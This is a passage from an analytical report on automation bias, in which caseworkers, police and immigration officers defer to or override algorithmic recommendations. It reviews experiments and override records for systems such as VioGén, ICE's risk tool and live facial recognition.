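Let $p$ be the chance, in her own estimation, that the recommendation is wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation costs her $A$ in blame, overriding a right one costs her $B$, and an override takes extra work, $T$. If she wants only to protect herself, she overrides when

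$$p > \frac{B + T}{A + B}$$

If both kinds of mistake bring equal blame and overriding takes no extra work, she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance ($A=1$, $B=4$), she has to be more than 80% sure the recommendation is wrong. Adding half a unit of work for overriding raises that threshold to 90%, though her judgement of the case is the same throughout.

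Blame avoidance also predicts that officials will override towards the safer-looking option and rarely away from it. A judge who releases a defendant against advice, for example, may face a scandal if that person commits a crime, whereas a needless detention never comes to light. An agency can check this prediction without knowing which recommendations were right. The American judges in Green's evidence fit the pattern, though blame may not be the reason.

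Workload targets raise $T$. If a caseworker has eleven minutes for each claim and an override takes thirty, she completes nearly two fewer claims for each override. Where targets matter, overrides should become rarer as deadlines approach and more common when caseloads fall. But Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper in which people left most of the work to the computer when loads were light and overruled it more often when loads were heavy.

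Both pressures can erode skill indirectly, because a caseworker who stops investigating doubtful flags out of caution also loses the practice that investigating gave her.

An agency can also have an incentive to spend less on keeping its caseworkers skilled. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors, and managers decide how much practice to pay for. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker works, so managers pay for less practice. In their simulation, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a strong checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. This happens even though the managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of errors.

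An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With a checker of middling quality, an organisation that bears all the harm detects 50% of errors at the first failure, while one that bears 30% of the harm detects 23%. This should worry a benefits agency, because a wrongly suspended payment hurts Mr Tobin far more than it hurts the agency. However, the model covers failures that everyone notices, and the software that cannot read his letter gives no sign of failing. The model also assumes that human skill can replace some of what the checker provides. Skill may keep its value where caseworkers know things that the software doesn't.

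### Reasons to expect the opposite

Experience might instead make caseworkers better supervisors. Someone who has dealt with three flags like Mr Tobin's may start opening every scanned letter. Some participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues preferred to work this way, using their understanding of the AI system's strengths and weaknesses to look for mistakes. If so, caseworkers should catch more of the familiar faults without a matching rise in false overrides, and catch fewer again when an update changes the faults.

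Caseworkers can learn a tool's faults only if the faults recur often enough, so a mediocre tool might preserve their skill better than an excellent one. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of practice in thinking about the process, and that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Caseworkers may also come to ignore the software. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. Ignoring the software would protect the caseworkers' skill, but it could also lead them to overrule correct recommendations. Suppose a caseworker ignores the software and decides 85% of claims correctly, whether or not the software is right about them. With two options per claim and software that is wrong 10% of the time, she would catch 85 of the 100 errors in a thousand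 recommendations, but she would also overrule 135 of the 900 correct ones.

Supervising a tool may instead improve caseworkers' judgment. A caseworker who reaches her own view and then sees a recommendation that is usually right gets more feedback than most officials ever do. Gan and Gan accept that some forms of assistance may preserve or improve learning, and cite an experiment on learning a programming library in which the results varied with how people used the AI. But the caseworker may also learn the tool's mistakes. If the tool never uses information from letters, she may come to treat letters as unimportant, so her unaided decisions on ordinary claims would improve while she caught a smaller share of the tool's mistakes.

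### Predictions for the first five years

The table gives the change expected from each mechanism, acting alone, between the first and fifth years. The software's error rate is assumed to stay the same except in the two rows on rarer errors.

| Mechanism | Override rate | Detection rate | Unaided decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Rarer errors, with feedback | Falls | Falls | No change |
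| Rarer errors, without feedback | Could rise or fall | Little change | No change |
| Skill decay | Could rise or fall | Falls early, then levels off | Worsen early, then level off |
| Lost training ground | Could rise or fall | Falls slowly, as staff turn over | Worse among newer staff only |
| Blame and workload | Falls | Falls | No change at first |
| Learning the tool's faults | Rises slightly | Rises | No change |
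| Ignoring the tool | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Learning from the tool | Falls | May fall | Improve on ordinary cases |

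## Controlled experiments with officials and volunteers

The mechanisms described so far would produce different patterns of error, but an agency's records rarely show which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers choose which ones are wrong, and can show the same case to some people with a recommendation and to others without it. They can then distinguish people who couldn't judge a case from people who could have judged it but deferred. Experiments on serving officials are rare, though, so much of the evidence comes from related professions and paid volunteers.

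### Benefits advisers with an unreliable chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran the recent experiment closest to welfare casework, reported in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 people from nonprofits in Los Angeles who help clients apply for food assistance. These advisers don't decide claims, and they cover so many programmes that they know less about each one than a government official would.

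Each adviser answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes that auditors find in real cases. Thirty-one advisers answered unaided. The other 94 saw a suggested answer beside each question, presented as a chatbot's but scripted by the researchers, who varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

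Advisers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, and those with suggestions averaged 70%, so the suggestions helped overall. To isolate the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at 35 questions for which at least some advisers had received one. The table shows the share of right answers.

| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
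| Easy | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| Medium | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% |

On the easy questions, advisers gave the right answer three-quarters of the time when unaided, but less than a third of the time when the screen showed a wrong suggestion. The researchers assigned advisers to the groups at random, so both groups should have known about the same amount. At least 45 answers in every 100 therefore went wrong because of the suggestion rather than a lack of knowledge. On the hard questions, unaided advisers did about as well as someone guessing, so they had little knowledge for a wrong suggestion to displace. Better training in the rules would mainly help with the hard questions.

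It is less clear that the advisers were wrong to defer. Unaided, they were right about half the time, and even the worst chatbot did slightly better. An adviser who followed that chatbot on every question would usually have scored higher than she did alone. But the advisers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, and the advisers reported following about 70% of suggestions.

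They also rejected many correct suggestions, answering 27% of the 35 questions wrongly when the suggestion was right (the false override rate). Their detection rate was at least 18.5%, and higher if some of them rejected a wrong suggestion but picked another wrong answer. Their overrides may therefore have had little to do with whether the suggestion was wrong. Advisers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored only 76%, a shortfall that Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau".

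The experiment could have made the advisers look worse than they are. More than a third failed an attention check, but the results for those who passed pointed the same way. A bigger problem is that the researchers asked everyone not to look anything up. An adviser at work could open the policy manual, and checking a source is one of the main ways to discover that a recommendation is wrong.

### Advice from a machine or from a person

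Other experiments give everyone the same advice and vary who it supposedly comes from. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work alongside a deliberately inaccurate score, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI system. If the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating when it was labeled as AI-generated rather than human. If the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

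If the same happened in a benefits office, it would be bad for people like Mr Tobin, because a fraud flag is a harsh recommendation. However, marking is a different task, and the experts' decisions did not affect any claimant's income.

In two earlier experiments on teacher evaluation, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

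The researchers reported this as a null result for automation bias, which is fair if the term means deferring more to machines than to people. But participants could have given too much weight to both the algorithm and the expert, and comparing the two would not reveal it. Gosciak and colleagues could detect excessive weight because their study included a group that received no advice.

### Advice that fits what people already think

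The second teacher experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

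An agency that looked only at averages could easily miss selective adherence. In the invented figures used earlier, caseworkers caught 30% of wrong recommendations. That could be an average of 40% for one group of claimants and 20% for another of the same size. Claimants in the second group would then be a third more likely to suffer from an error the software made about them.

Police officers also favour advice that matches their expectations, though here the expectations come from their work. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police had developed, predicted the suspects' escape route and recommended one of two places to go. Earlier interviews had established which place most officers would choose. After a cash-machine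 robbery, for example, they expect the suspects to drive off fast along a motorway. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place or the other one.

On a seven-point scale, officers' trust averaged about 5.3 when the recommendation matched professional judgement and 4.9 when it didn't. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, although this link was only just statistically significant. The researchers concluded that automation bias seems a less prominent risk in frontline work than people have feared.

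The experiment gives limited support for that conclusion. Neither place was the right answer, so nobody could measure how often officers caught an error. The researchers also excluded from their analysis a group of officers who had received no recommendation, which makes it hard to say how often the advice changed anyone's choice. A trust score of 4.9 out of 7 for advice that contradicts an officer's experience doesn't indicate much scepticism either.

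Professional judgement is also limited as a safeguard because it helps only against recommendations that look wrong to an experienced officer. If the software has learned from the same past cases as the officer, the two may share mistaken assumptions, and she will then trust a wrong recommendation more because it confirms what she thought.

### The EU's test of oversight against discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers stop a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants for jobs and loans. These participants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to return to a lender who had given them money to invest.

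The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" models left both characteristics out. 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. Some chose alone, while others saw grades from either a fair model or a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

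The professionals followed the discriminatory models as readily as the fair ones, but neither had much influence on individual choices. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed the overall pattern of choices. Professionals who chose alone favoured women, those with a fair model showed no gender preference, and those with a generic model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

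EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Gaudeul and colleagues placed more emphasis on people's reluctance to take advice. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model. The two readings are compatible, because someone can ignore most of a model's recommendations and still absorb some of its bias.

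The payment scheme complicates any conclusion about skill. The generic models scored about 92% for accuracy and the fair ones about 85%, though the researchers did not check this on separate data. Overriding a generic model for the sake of fairness could therefore cost a participant money. In later interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Participants may have been able to see the discrimination but had little reason to act on it.

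*Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the human resources trade publication HCAMag, reports a similar influence in a University of Washington study of simulated hiring. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. When the suggestions were biased, participants' choices mirrored the bias.

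### Whether professionals do better than volunteers

Much of the laboratory evidence for automation bias comes from people with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and gave them work they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job, which included all four that found no automation bias.

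In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public made an identification, saw a recommendation from a decision-support system and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These figures are shares of trials, not detection rates. The researchers note that they tested only errors of commission, not omission.

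The benefits advisers fit this pattern less well, since wrong suggestions cut their accuracy by about 18 percentage points even though they were professionals answering questions about their own field. In a survey experiment with 772 serving caseworkers from 39 Danish unemployment agencies, input from decision-support software also directly affected how they assessed clients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable.

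Job title is probably a poor predictor of who will resist a wrong recommendation. Having already formed an answer to compare with it may matter more. The cadets had just given their own answer when they saw the recommendation, while the advisers saw it together with the question, so some advisers who could have worked out the answer may never have tried.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

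If that is right, caseworkers should do better when they record a decision first, as Green expected. The low switching rates at West Point are consistent with this. But the cadets and the Los Angeles advisers all answered first, so comparing them can't show how much answering first helped. The gap between the two groups could just as well come from their different tasks.

Deciding first does have one clear benefit, because it allows researchers to separate skill from deference. Take a task with two options. Let $a$ be the share of cases with wrong recommendations that a caseworker would decide correctly unaided, and $s$ the share of those correct answers she gives up when she sees the recommendation. If she never changes an answer that the recommendation supports, then her detection rate is

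$$D = a(1-s)$$

Suppose a caseworker is right 70% of the time unaided and gives up one in ten of her correct answers when the system contradicts them. She catches 63% of wrong recommendations. Of the 37% she misses, 30 percentage points come from her own mistakes and 7 from deference. If her unaided accuracy falls to 55% after some years and she still gives up one correct answer in ten, she catches only 49.5%. An experiment that measured only how often she switched answers would show her to be as resistant to bad advice as before.

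Asking caseworkers to decide before they see the software's recommendation can protect a skill they already have, but it can't replace one they have lost. It also takes time, which an agency may have bought the software to save.

### Explanations, warnings and experience

Explanations have helped little in the experiments with police officers. Selten and colleagues gave some officers a short reason for each recommendation (for example, that robbers often flee by motorway) and found no significant effect on trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired officers and lay users. The combined version increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions, and no version helped people judge how much to trust the system.

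This is less surprising if the explanation draws on the same data as the recommendation. An explanation of Mr Tobin's flag might be that a payroll file shows £1,900 in March and he declared nothing. Both facts are true and make the flag more convincing, but the explanation would leave out the employer's letter. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word beside each answer so that people can check the answer themselves. That could help when the software has misread a rule, though less when it lacks a fact, and only if people have the time and motivation to read the quotation.

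A caseworker who receives a general warning that a tool is sometimes wrong still doesn't know when it is wrong. She may override the tool more often, which would raise both her detection rate and her false override rate. Gosciak and colleagues report that earlier research found limited evidence that warnings work, and they caution that warnings might reduce trust in accurate suggestions.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment included a much more specific warning. The researchers told participants who used a generic model that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much each characteristic had contributed to a grade. These participants followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. The warning may have had some effect, but the experiment could not measure it because everyone who used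 the generic model was warned. Even with the warning, the model turned a preference for women into a preference for men.

The Los Angeles results offer little evidence that ordinary experience teaches people where a tool goes wrong. An adviser's years of work and how often she used chatbots were each at most weakly related to her score. An agency could instead train staff on a tool's known errors, which might work better because it would show them specific faults to look for. A convincing test of such training would have to include new cases and count false overrides, since people who have just seen twenty examples of a fault may start to see it where it doesn't exist.

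### What a short session leaves out

Most of these tasks were brief. The benefits advisers spent about half an hour on theirs, at a median of 37 seconds per question. The hiring and banking professionals made twelve choices, and the Dutch officers considered at most three incidents. Complacency might take weeks to develop. The advisers showed no sign of it, since their agreement with the chatbot stayed level from the first question to the last.

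The researchers also set the error rates, often far above what an agency would tolerate. Every score that Goulas and colleagues showed was wrong. High error rates are sensible in a study of errors, because a tool that is right 98% of the time would make only about one mistake in 45 questions. But participants then see wrong recommendations much more often than most caseworkers do, and people search differently when what they are looking for is rare.

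*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to risk scores as she sees them in a larger share of her cases. If real judges behave this way, an experiment that supplies scores in half of the cases will underestimate the scores' influence in a court that supplies them in all. The model is a hypothesis about judges, useful mainly for showing that an experiment's design can change the behaviour it measures.

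Low stakes may distort the results in either direction. The Joint Research Centre's participants earned around five euros from their choices. Their careless answers harmed no one, which could make them check less than they would at work, but no manager queried their overrides, so they could also override more. *Value alignment in the public sector*, a trial registered for May and June 2026, was designed to test how management style affects officials' reliance on AI, but it too uses an online survey with hypothetical situations. Randomised trials inside agencies, such as the child-protection trial that Grimon and Mills (2025) describe in *Better Together?*, involve real cases.

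An experiment that tests each person only once cannot measure loss of skill. The weak link between chatbot use and scores in Los Angeles does not show that regular users kept their skills, because advisers chose how much to use chatbots and the technology was still new. The advisers had about four years' experience on average when they took part in mid-2025, so a typical adviser had started before chatbots were in general use. Unaided advisers' score of 75% on easy questions therefore largely reflects people who learned the rules without a chatbot. Advisers who learn the job with one could score lower.

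## Override records in policing and immigration

Agencies' own records cover real decisions by serving officials over many years, which short experiments do not. But they usually count overrides without showing which were right. Suppose two agencies each decide 1,000 cases with two possible outcomes, and caseworkers at both override 5% of recommendations. Each agency's records would show 50 overrides, but usually not how many of them were right.

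| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 150 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Corrective overrides | 50 | 10 |
| Overrides of right recommendations | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 180 |

Caseworkers in the first agency catch every error. Those in the second miss 140 and add 40 of their own, so 180 people get a wrong decision, 30 more than if the software had decided alone.

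If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding does more good than harm only when more than half of the overrides are corrective. But the two mistakes can differ greatly in severity. A woman may die if police fail to protect her from a violent partner, whereas protecting a woman who was in no danger takes some patrol time. If the first mistake is 20 times as bad as the second, overriding towards protection is worthwhile even when only one override in 20 is corrective. A police force could therefore reasonably want its officers to make many overrides that prove unnecessary.

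### How Spanish police score the risk of partner violence

Spain's Interior Ministry has run VioGén, a system for tracking cases of partner violence, since July 2007. When a woman reports her partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form and the software estimates the risk that the partner will attack her again. By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that sets the current procedure.

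Each risk factor that the officer marks as present, such as threats or the use of a weapon, adds a fixed weight to a total, and the total places the case in one of five levels. The table gives the cut-offs for the form that police adopted in 2016 and the share of active cases at each level in 2021, both from Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). The examples of protection come from a ministry handbook, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018).

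| Risk level | Score | Example of police protection | Active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not observed | Up to 9.4 | Advice on rights and self-protection | 45.3% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | Occasional phone calls | 41.8% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | Occasional checks at home and work | 12.0% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | Frequent checks at home and work | 0.8% |
| Extreme | Above 45.3 | Constant guard | 0.02% |

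The designers set the cut-offs partly to avoid missing dangerous cases and partly to match the resources police had for protection. A "low" score therefore reflects both how much danger a woman is in and how many women the police can protect. An officer could reasonably think that a woman rated low needs more protection even when the software has worked as intended.

At the end of the form, the screen summarises the answers and asks whether the officer agrees with the automatic level. González Álvarez and colleagues write that an officer who disagrees can choose another level and give reasons. By 2020 officers could only raise the level, according to the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020). The ministry had also added a second calculation, the H scale, which checks cases rated medium or below for signs of possible homicide and automatically raises some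 of them.

Both changes alter what an override rate means. Officers can no longer lower a score they think is too high, so those disagreements no longer appear in the record. The H scale also raises some scores that officers might otherwise have raised.

Officers can also influence the score through their answers. A worried officer could answer "yes" when unsure, get a higher risk level and then accept it. González Álvarez and colleagues found that a follow-up form produced a somewhat different spread of risk levels in everyday use than in its validation study. This did not surprise them, since officers were using the system according to their own judgement and experience. If some of that judgement goes into the answers, the record will show agreement where an officer has in effect overruled the software.

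### Where the 95% figure comes from

Nearly every account of VioGén reports that officers accept about 95% of its scores. The ministry's handbook credits this figure to a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona, who also contributed to the handbook. The figure therefore describes officers using a form that police replaced in 2016, and it predates both the H scale and the 2025 overhaul.

Eticas repeated the figure in 2022 with the 2014 citation, but later sources dropped the date. A New York Times investigation that The Star republished in 2024 attributed the figure to officials. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) credits it to Eticas, so a reader could easily mistake it for a recent audit finding.

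The officials may have had a newer count. If so, officers accepted about the same share of scores after seventeen years of VioGén as after seven. That would be weak evidence that they had kept their skill, because the ministry changed the form and stopped officers from lowering scores between the two counts.

Officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, and Eticas concludes that they treat it as more than a recommendation and let the system decide for them. That may be right, but officers may also have overridden few scores because most were sound. Staff in Poland's employment offices overrode their software even less often than the officers' 5%. Eticas also cites an observation that police relied more on automatic scores when the pandemic increased their workload. This fits with busy officers checking less, but Eticas gives no rates.

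More could be learned from the ministry's own data, which would include about 355,000 changed assessments if officers changed 5% of 7.1 million. Among women whom the software rated low-risk, analysts could compare later attacks on those whose level an officer raised with attacks on those whose level stayed the same. If the women whose level officers raised were attacked more often, that would suggest officers had recognised danger that the software missed.

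Fewer attacks after an officer raised the risk level would be harder to interpret, because the higher level brings more protection, which may prevent the attack the officer feared. González Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in validating the score itself. Comparing women in similar circumstances with similar protection would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Killings after a low score

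The New York Times also examined reports by a Spanish judicial body on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. Of these women, 55 (56%) had a score of negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247 (22%), but 247 is the number of women killed after an assessment since 2007, which includes women whose scores are unknown because the ministry declined to release them all.

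More than half of these deaths were among women at the two lowest levels, to whom the score assigned the least protection, but about 83% of women with active cases in 2024 were at those levels. If that proportion had been the same throughout, women at the higher levels would have been killed at nearly four times the rate of the others. This estimate is rough because the killings happened over many years and police gave the higher-rated women more protection, but it suggests that the score does separate greater from lesser danger.

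It is harder to say how many of the 55 scores an officer should have overruled. The ministry objects that some killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. It also points out that only about 0.03% of the women who have reported violence since 2007 have been killed. An officer who raised every low score would mostly be protecting women who were not going to be killed. Further violence is much more common. According to the ministry, 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again.

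Individual files show more about what officers could have known. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. An officer answered 35 questions, the software produced a low score and the police accepted it. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours told the New York Times that police had not interviewed them, and a police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. An officer relying on that interview, however skilled, might have had little reason to doubt the score, but more time and a few conversations with neighbours could have provided one.

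In another case, officers did change the score, but they made it less accurate. Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, describes a Spanish court ruling of September 2020 about a woman who had asked for a protection order. The software rated her risk as low, and officers lowered the rating to "not observed" without investigating further. A judge refused the order, partly because of the officers' rating, and the woman's husband killed her a month later. The court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay compensation (Estévez Mendoza, *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*).

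According to Del Pozo Pérez, the officers had also left important facts out of the form, including the husband's record of partner violence and the woman's report of sexual violence. With those facts, the software would have produced a much higher score. The officers were therefore partly responsible for the low score, and they then compounded their error.

This appears to be the killing of Stefany González Escarraman in 2016, although The Star attributes the lowest rating in her case to VioGén itself. If The Star is right, officers accepted a wrong recommendation instead of overriding it with a worse rating. The passage of the ruling that Del Pozo Pérez quotes supports an override, because it says the officers had rated the risk "not observed". Officers may now only raise a score, which prevents that kind of override, but they can still leave facts out of the form.

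### What the 2025 overhaul changes

A new version, VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025. The software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about her, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Other changes include personalised protection plans and easier sharing of information between agencies. Sanz Gallardo sees the overhaul as an attempt to give officers more room to judge each case fully. She gives no figures on attacks or overrides since the new version took effect.

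Asking for more information could prevent some errors like the one in Hemid's case, if officers have time to collect it. Removing the bottom level will also change the override rate, even if the officers' views stay the same. Suppose officers used to raise 50 scores in every 1,000 assessments, 20 of them from "not observed" to "low". If the software now rates those 20 women "low" from the start, the override rate falls from 5% to 3%.

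The order that introduced VioGén 2 covers training in more detail than many rules do. Officers with access to the system must take courses and renew the training periodically, and the ministry must keep evidence that they passed. But these provisions are in a clause on data protection, which doesn't require anyone to test whether officers can recognise a score that is too low.

### Detention recommendations in the United States

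Overrides are much better documented at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people for immigration violations. In 2012 it introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, a tool that combines database records with interview answers to rate a person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, describe its four original recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond, refer to a supervisor, or release. A supervisor makes the final decision. The law required detention for about 18% of people in custody, so agreement with the tool in those cases is not evidence of anyone's judgement.

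The tool was supposed to reduce detention, and many officers disliked it. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. They counted "dissent", meaning written disagreement with the tool by officers or supervisors. Most of it consisted of supervisors' overrides. Dissent was very high at first. The administration responded by adding, deleting and reweighting risk factors, producing 19 versions of the tool in about four years. Dissent declined over the period as a whole.

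Some of that decline can be explained without any change in the officers' ability. If an agency edits its software until the recommendations match what officers already wanted to do, officers will override it less, even if they are just as skilled or as prejudiced as before.

Officers' rate of dissent also changed while the tool stayed the same. Under one version of the tool, it fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 presidential election. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers may have been getting used to the tool. As the 2016 election approached, dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14%. The officers' association had endorsed Donald Trump, and the study reports a measurable effect on officers' decisions in the days after the endorsement.

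Such changes are hard to attribute to skill, because officers don't gain or lose enough knowledge in a few months to triple their rate of disagreement. The mix of cases may have contributed, since Koulish and Calvo found that officers' dissent varied with the caseload at their processing centre. Dissent also varied by day of the week, with more on Thursdays and less on Fridays, so an agency that compared different days could mistake the difference for a change in competence.

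Officers overrode low-risk ratings more often than high-risk ones, as we would expect if they were trying to avoid blame. Koulish and Calvo put more weight on the officers' preference for tougher enforcement. Both explanations fit the pattern, and under either one an officer could have known that the low-risk rating was accurate.

### When the tool stopped recommending release

ICE later removed the bond recommendation from the tool in 2015 and the release recommendation in 2017. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) used the 2017 change to estimate how much the recommendations had influenced officers. The change was sudden, so the people ICE arrested shortly before and shortly after it should have been similar, and mostly the same officers were deciding their cases.

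Releases fell by about half, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%, while officers followed the tool's detention recommendations only slightly less often than before. If officers had been judging each case independently, they would have overridden the tool more often and kept releasing about as many people.

Automation bias should not be assumed to explain all of this. Officers could have taken the removal of the release option as a sign of what the agency now wanted, and Hausman's title describes the tool as a form of policy. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool to order a release. Some officers therefore still judged that a person should be released, and said so, but lacked the final authority to decide, so their ability to assess a case might not have changed.

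Hausman's study is strong evidence that a tool's design can change officials' decisions quickly and on a large scale. It can't show whether the earlier releases were right, and it was not meant to measure skill. Koulish and Evans go further and argue that ICE used the tool to legitimise detention rather than limit it. They report that by 2019 the agency was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level. When a tool gives the same answer for almost everyone, officials get little practice at telling cases apart, although none of these studies tested whether ICE officers had become worse at it.

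### A button to accept, an explanation to reject

The UK Home Office uses two tools whose design may discourage caseworkers from overriding them. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends people for immigration enforcement action. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) supports reviews of whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS tag.

In November 2024 the Guardian described IPIC training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. An official accepts a recommendation by clicking a button and confirming that other Home Office records are up to date. To reject one, the official must tick boxes for the reasons and write an explanation. The Home Office replied that IPIC follows fixed rules rather than learning from data, and that a person considers every recommendation.

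Privacy International complained about both tools to the data protection regulator in August 2025. Its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) comes with training guides and manuals for caseworkers and managers. The complaint's central concern is much the same whether or not IPIC learns from data, because a fixed rule can also be wrong about a person, and an official short of time has the same reason to let its result stand.

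The earlier formula for blame and workload illustrates the possible effect. If an official would get equal blame for either kind of mistake, and writing an explanation is a fifth as unpleasant as being blamed, she will override only when she is more than 60% sure the recommendation is wrong, so at 55% she will accept a recommendation she thinks is probably mistaken.

VioGén and the ICE tool also prompt officials for reasons when they disagree. This makes sense because the reasons may be the only record of information the official had and the software lacked, and VioGén's designers wanted them to help improve the system. An agency could keep these benefits and reduce the imbalance between accepting and overriding by also asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances. Unlike a count of clicks, those answers would give the agency some evidence of whether officials had looked at the file.

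### Face matches that officers can check on the street

A face match is easier to check than a forecast of violence or absconding, which takes months to prove wrong, if the error is ever discovered. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers when two faces look alike. Officers decide whether the match is credible, and if they stop the person, they can usually find out within minutes whether it is correct.

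In 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, reviewed the London Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition. They analysed 42 alerts from six deployments. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to act on the other 26. They lost four of the people flagged in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 matches were wrong and eight were right.

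These officers overrode 38% of alerts, more than seven times the rate usually given for VioGén, but still accepted many that were wrong. They caught at most 53% of the errors (16 of 30), and only if all 16 rejected alerts were wrong and the four people who got away were correct matches. The rate would be lower if any of the 16 people whom officers ignored were on the watchlist, which nobody checked. Fussey and Murray also observed that officers tended to start by presuming they should intervene.

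Wrong alerts have since become much rarer. For the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts among roughly two thousand, from more than three million faces scanned. Officers review only the alerts, and about one in 200 of those was wrong. The force often expresses false alerts as a share of all faces scanned instead, which makes the error rate look tiny.

This is a great improvement for the public, but ten errors a year are too few to measure how well officers catch them. If officers caught seven of the ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. People also tend to miss rare targets, so officers who used to reject more than a third of alerts may now be slower to doubt one. Arrests after false face matches elsewhere show that a single missed error can do serious harm.

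## Field studies in child-protection screening

Police and immigration records rarely show which recommendations were wrong. Researchers studying American child protection have come closer to finding out, partly through luck. One county's software displayed faulty scores for two and a half years, and another county let researchers choose at random which families' scores its caseworkers could see.

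### From a phone call to an investigation

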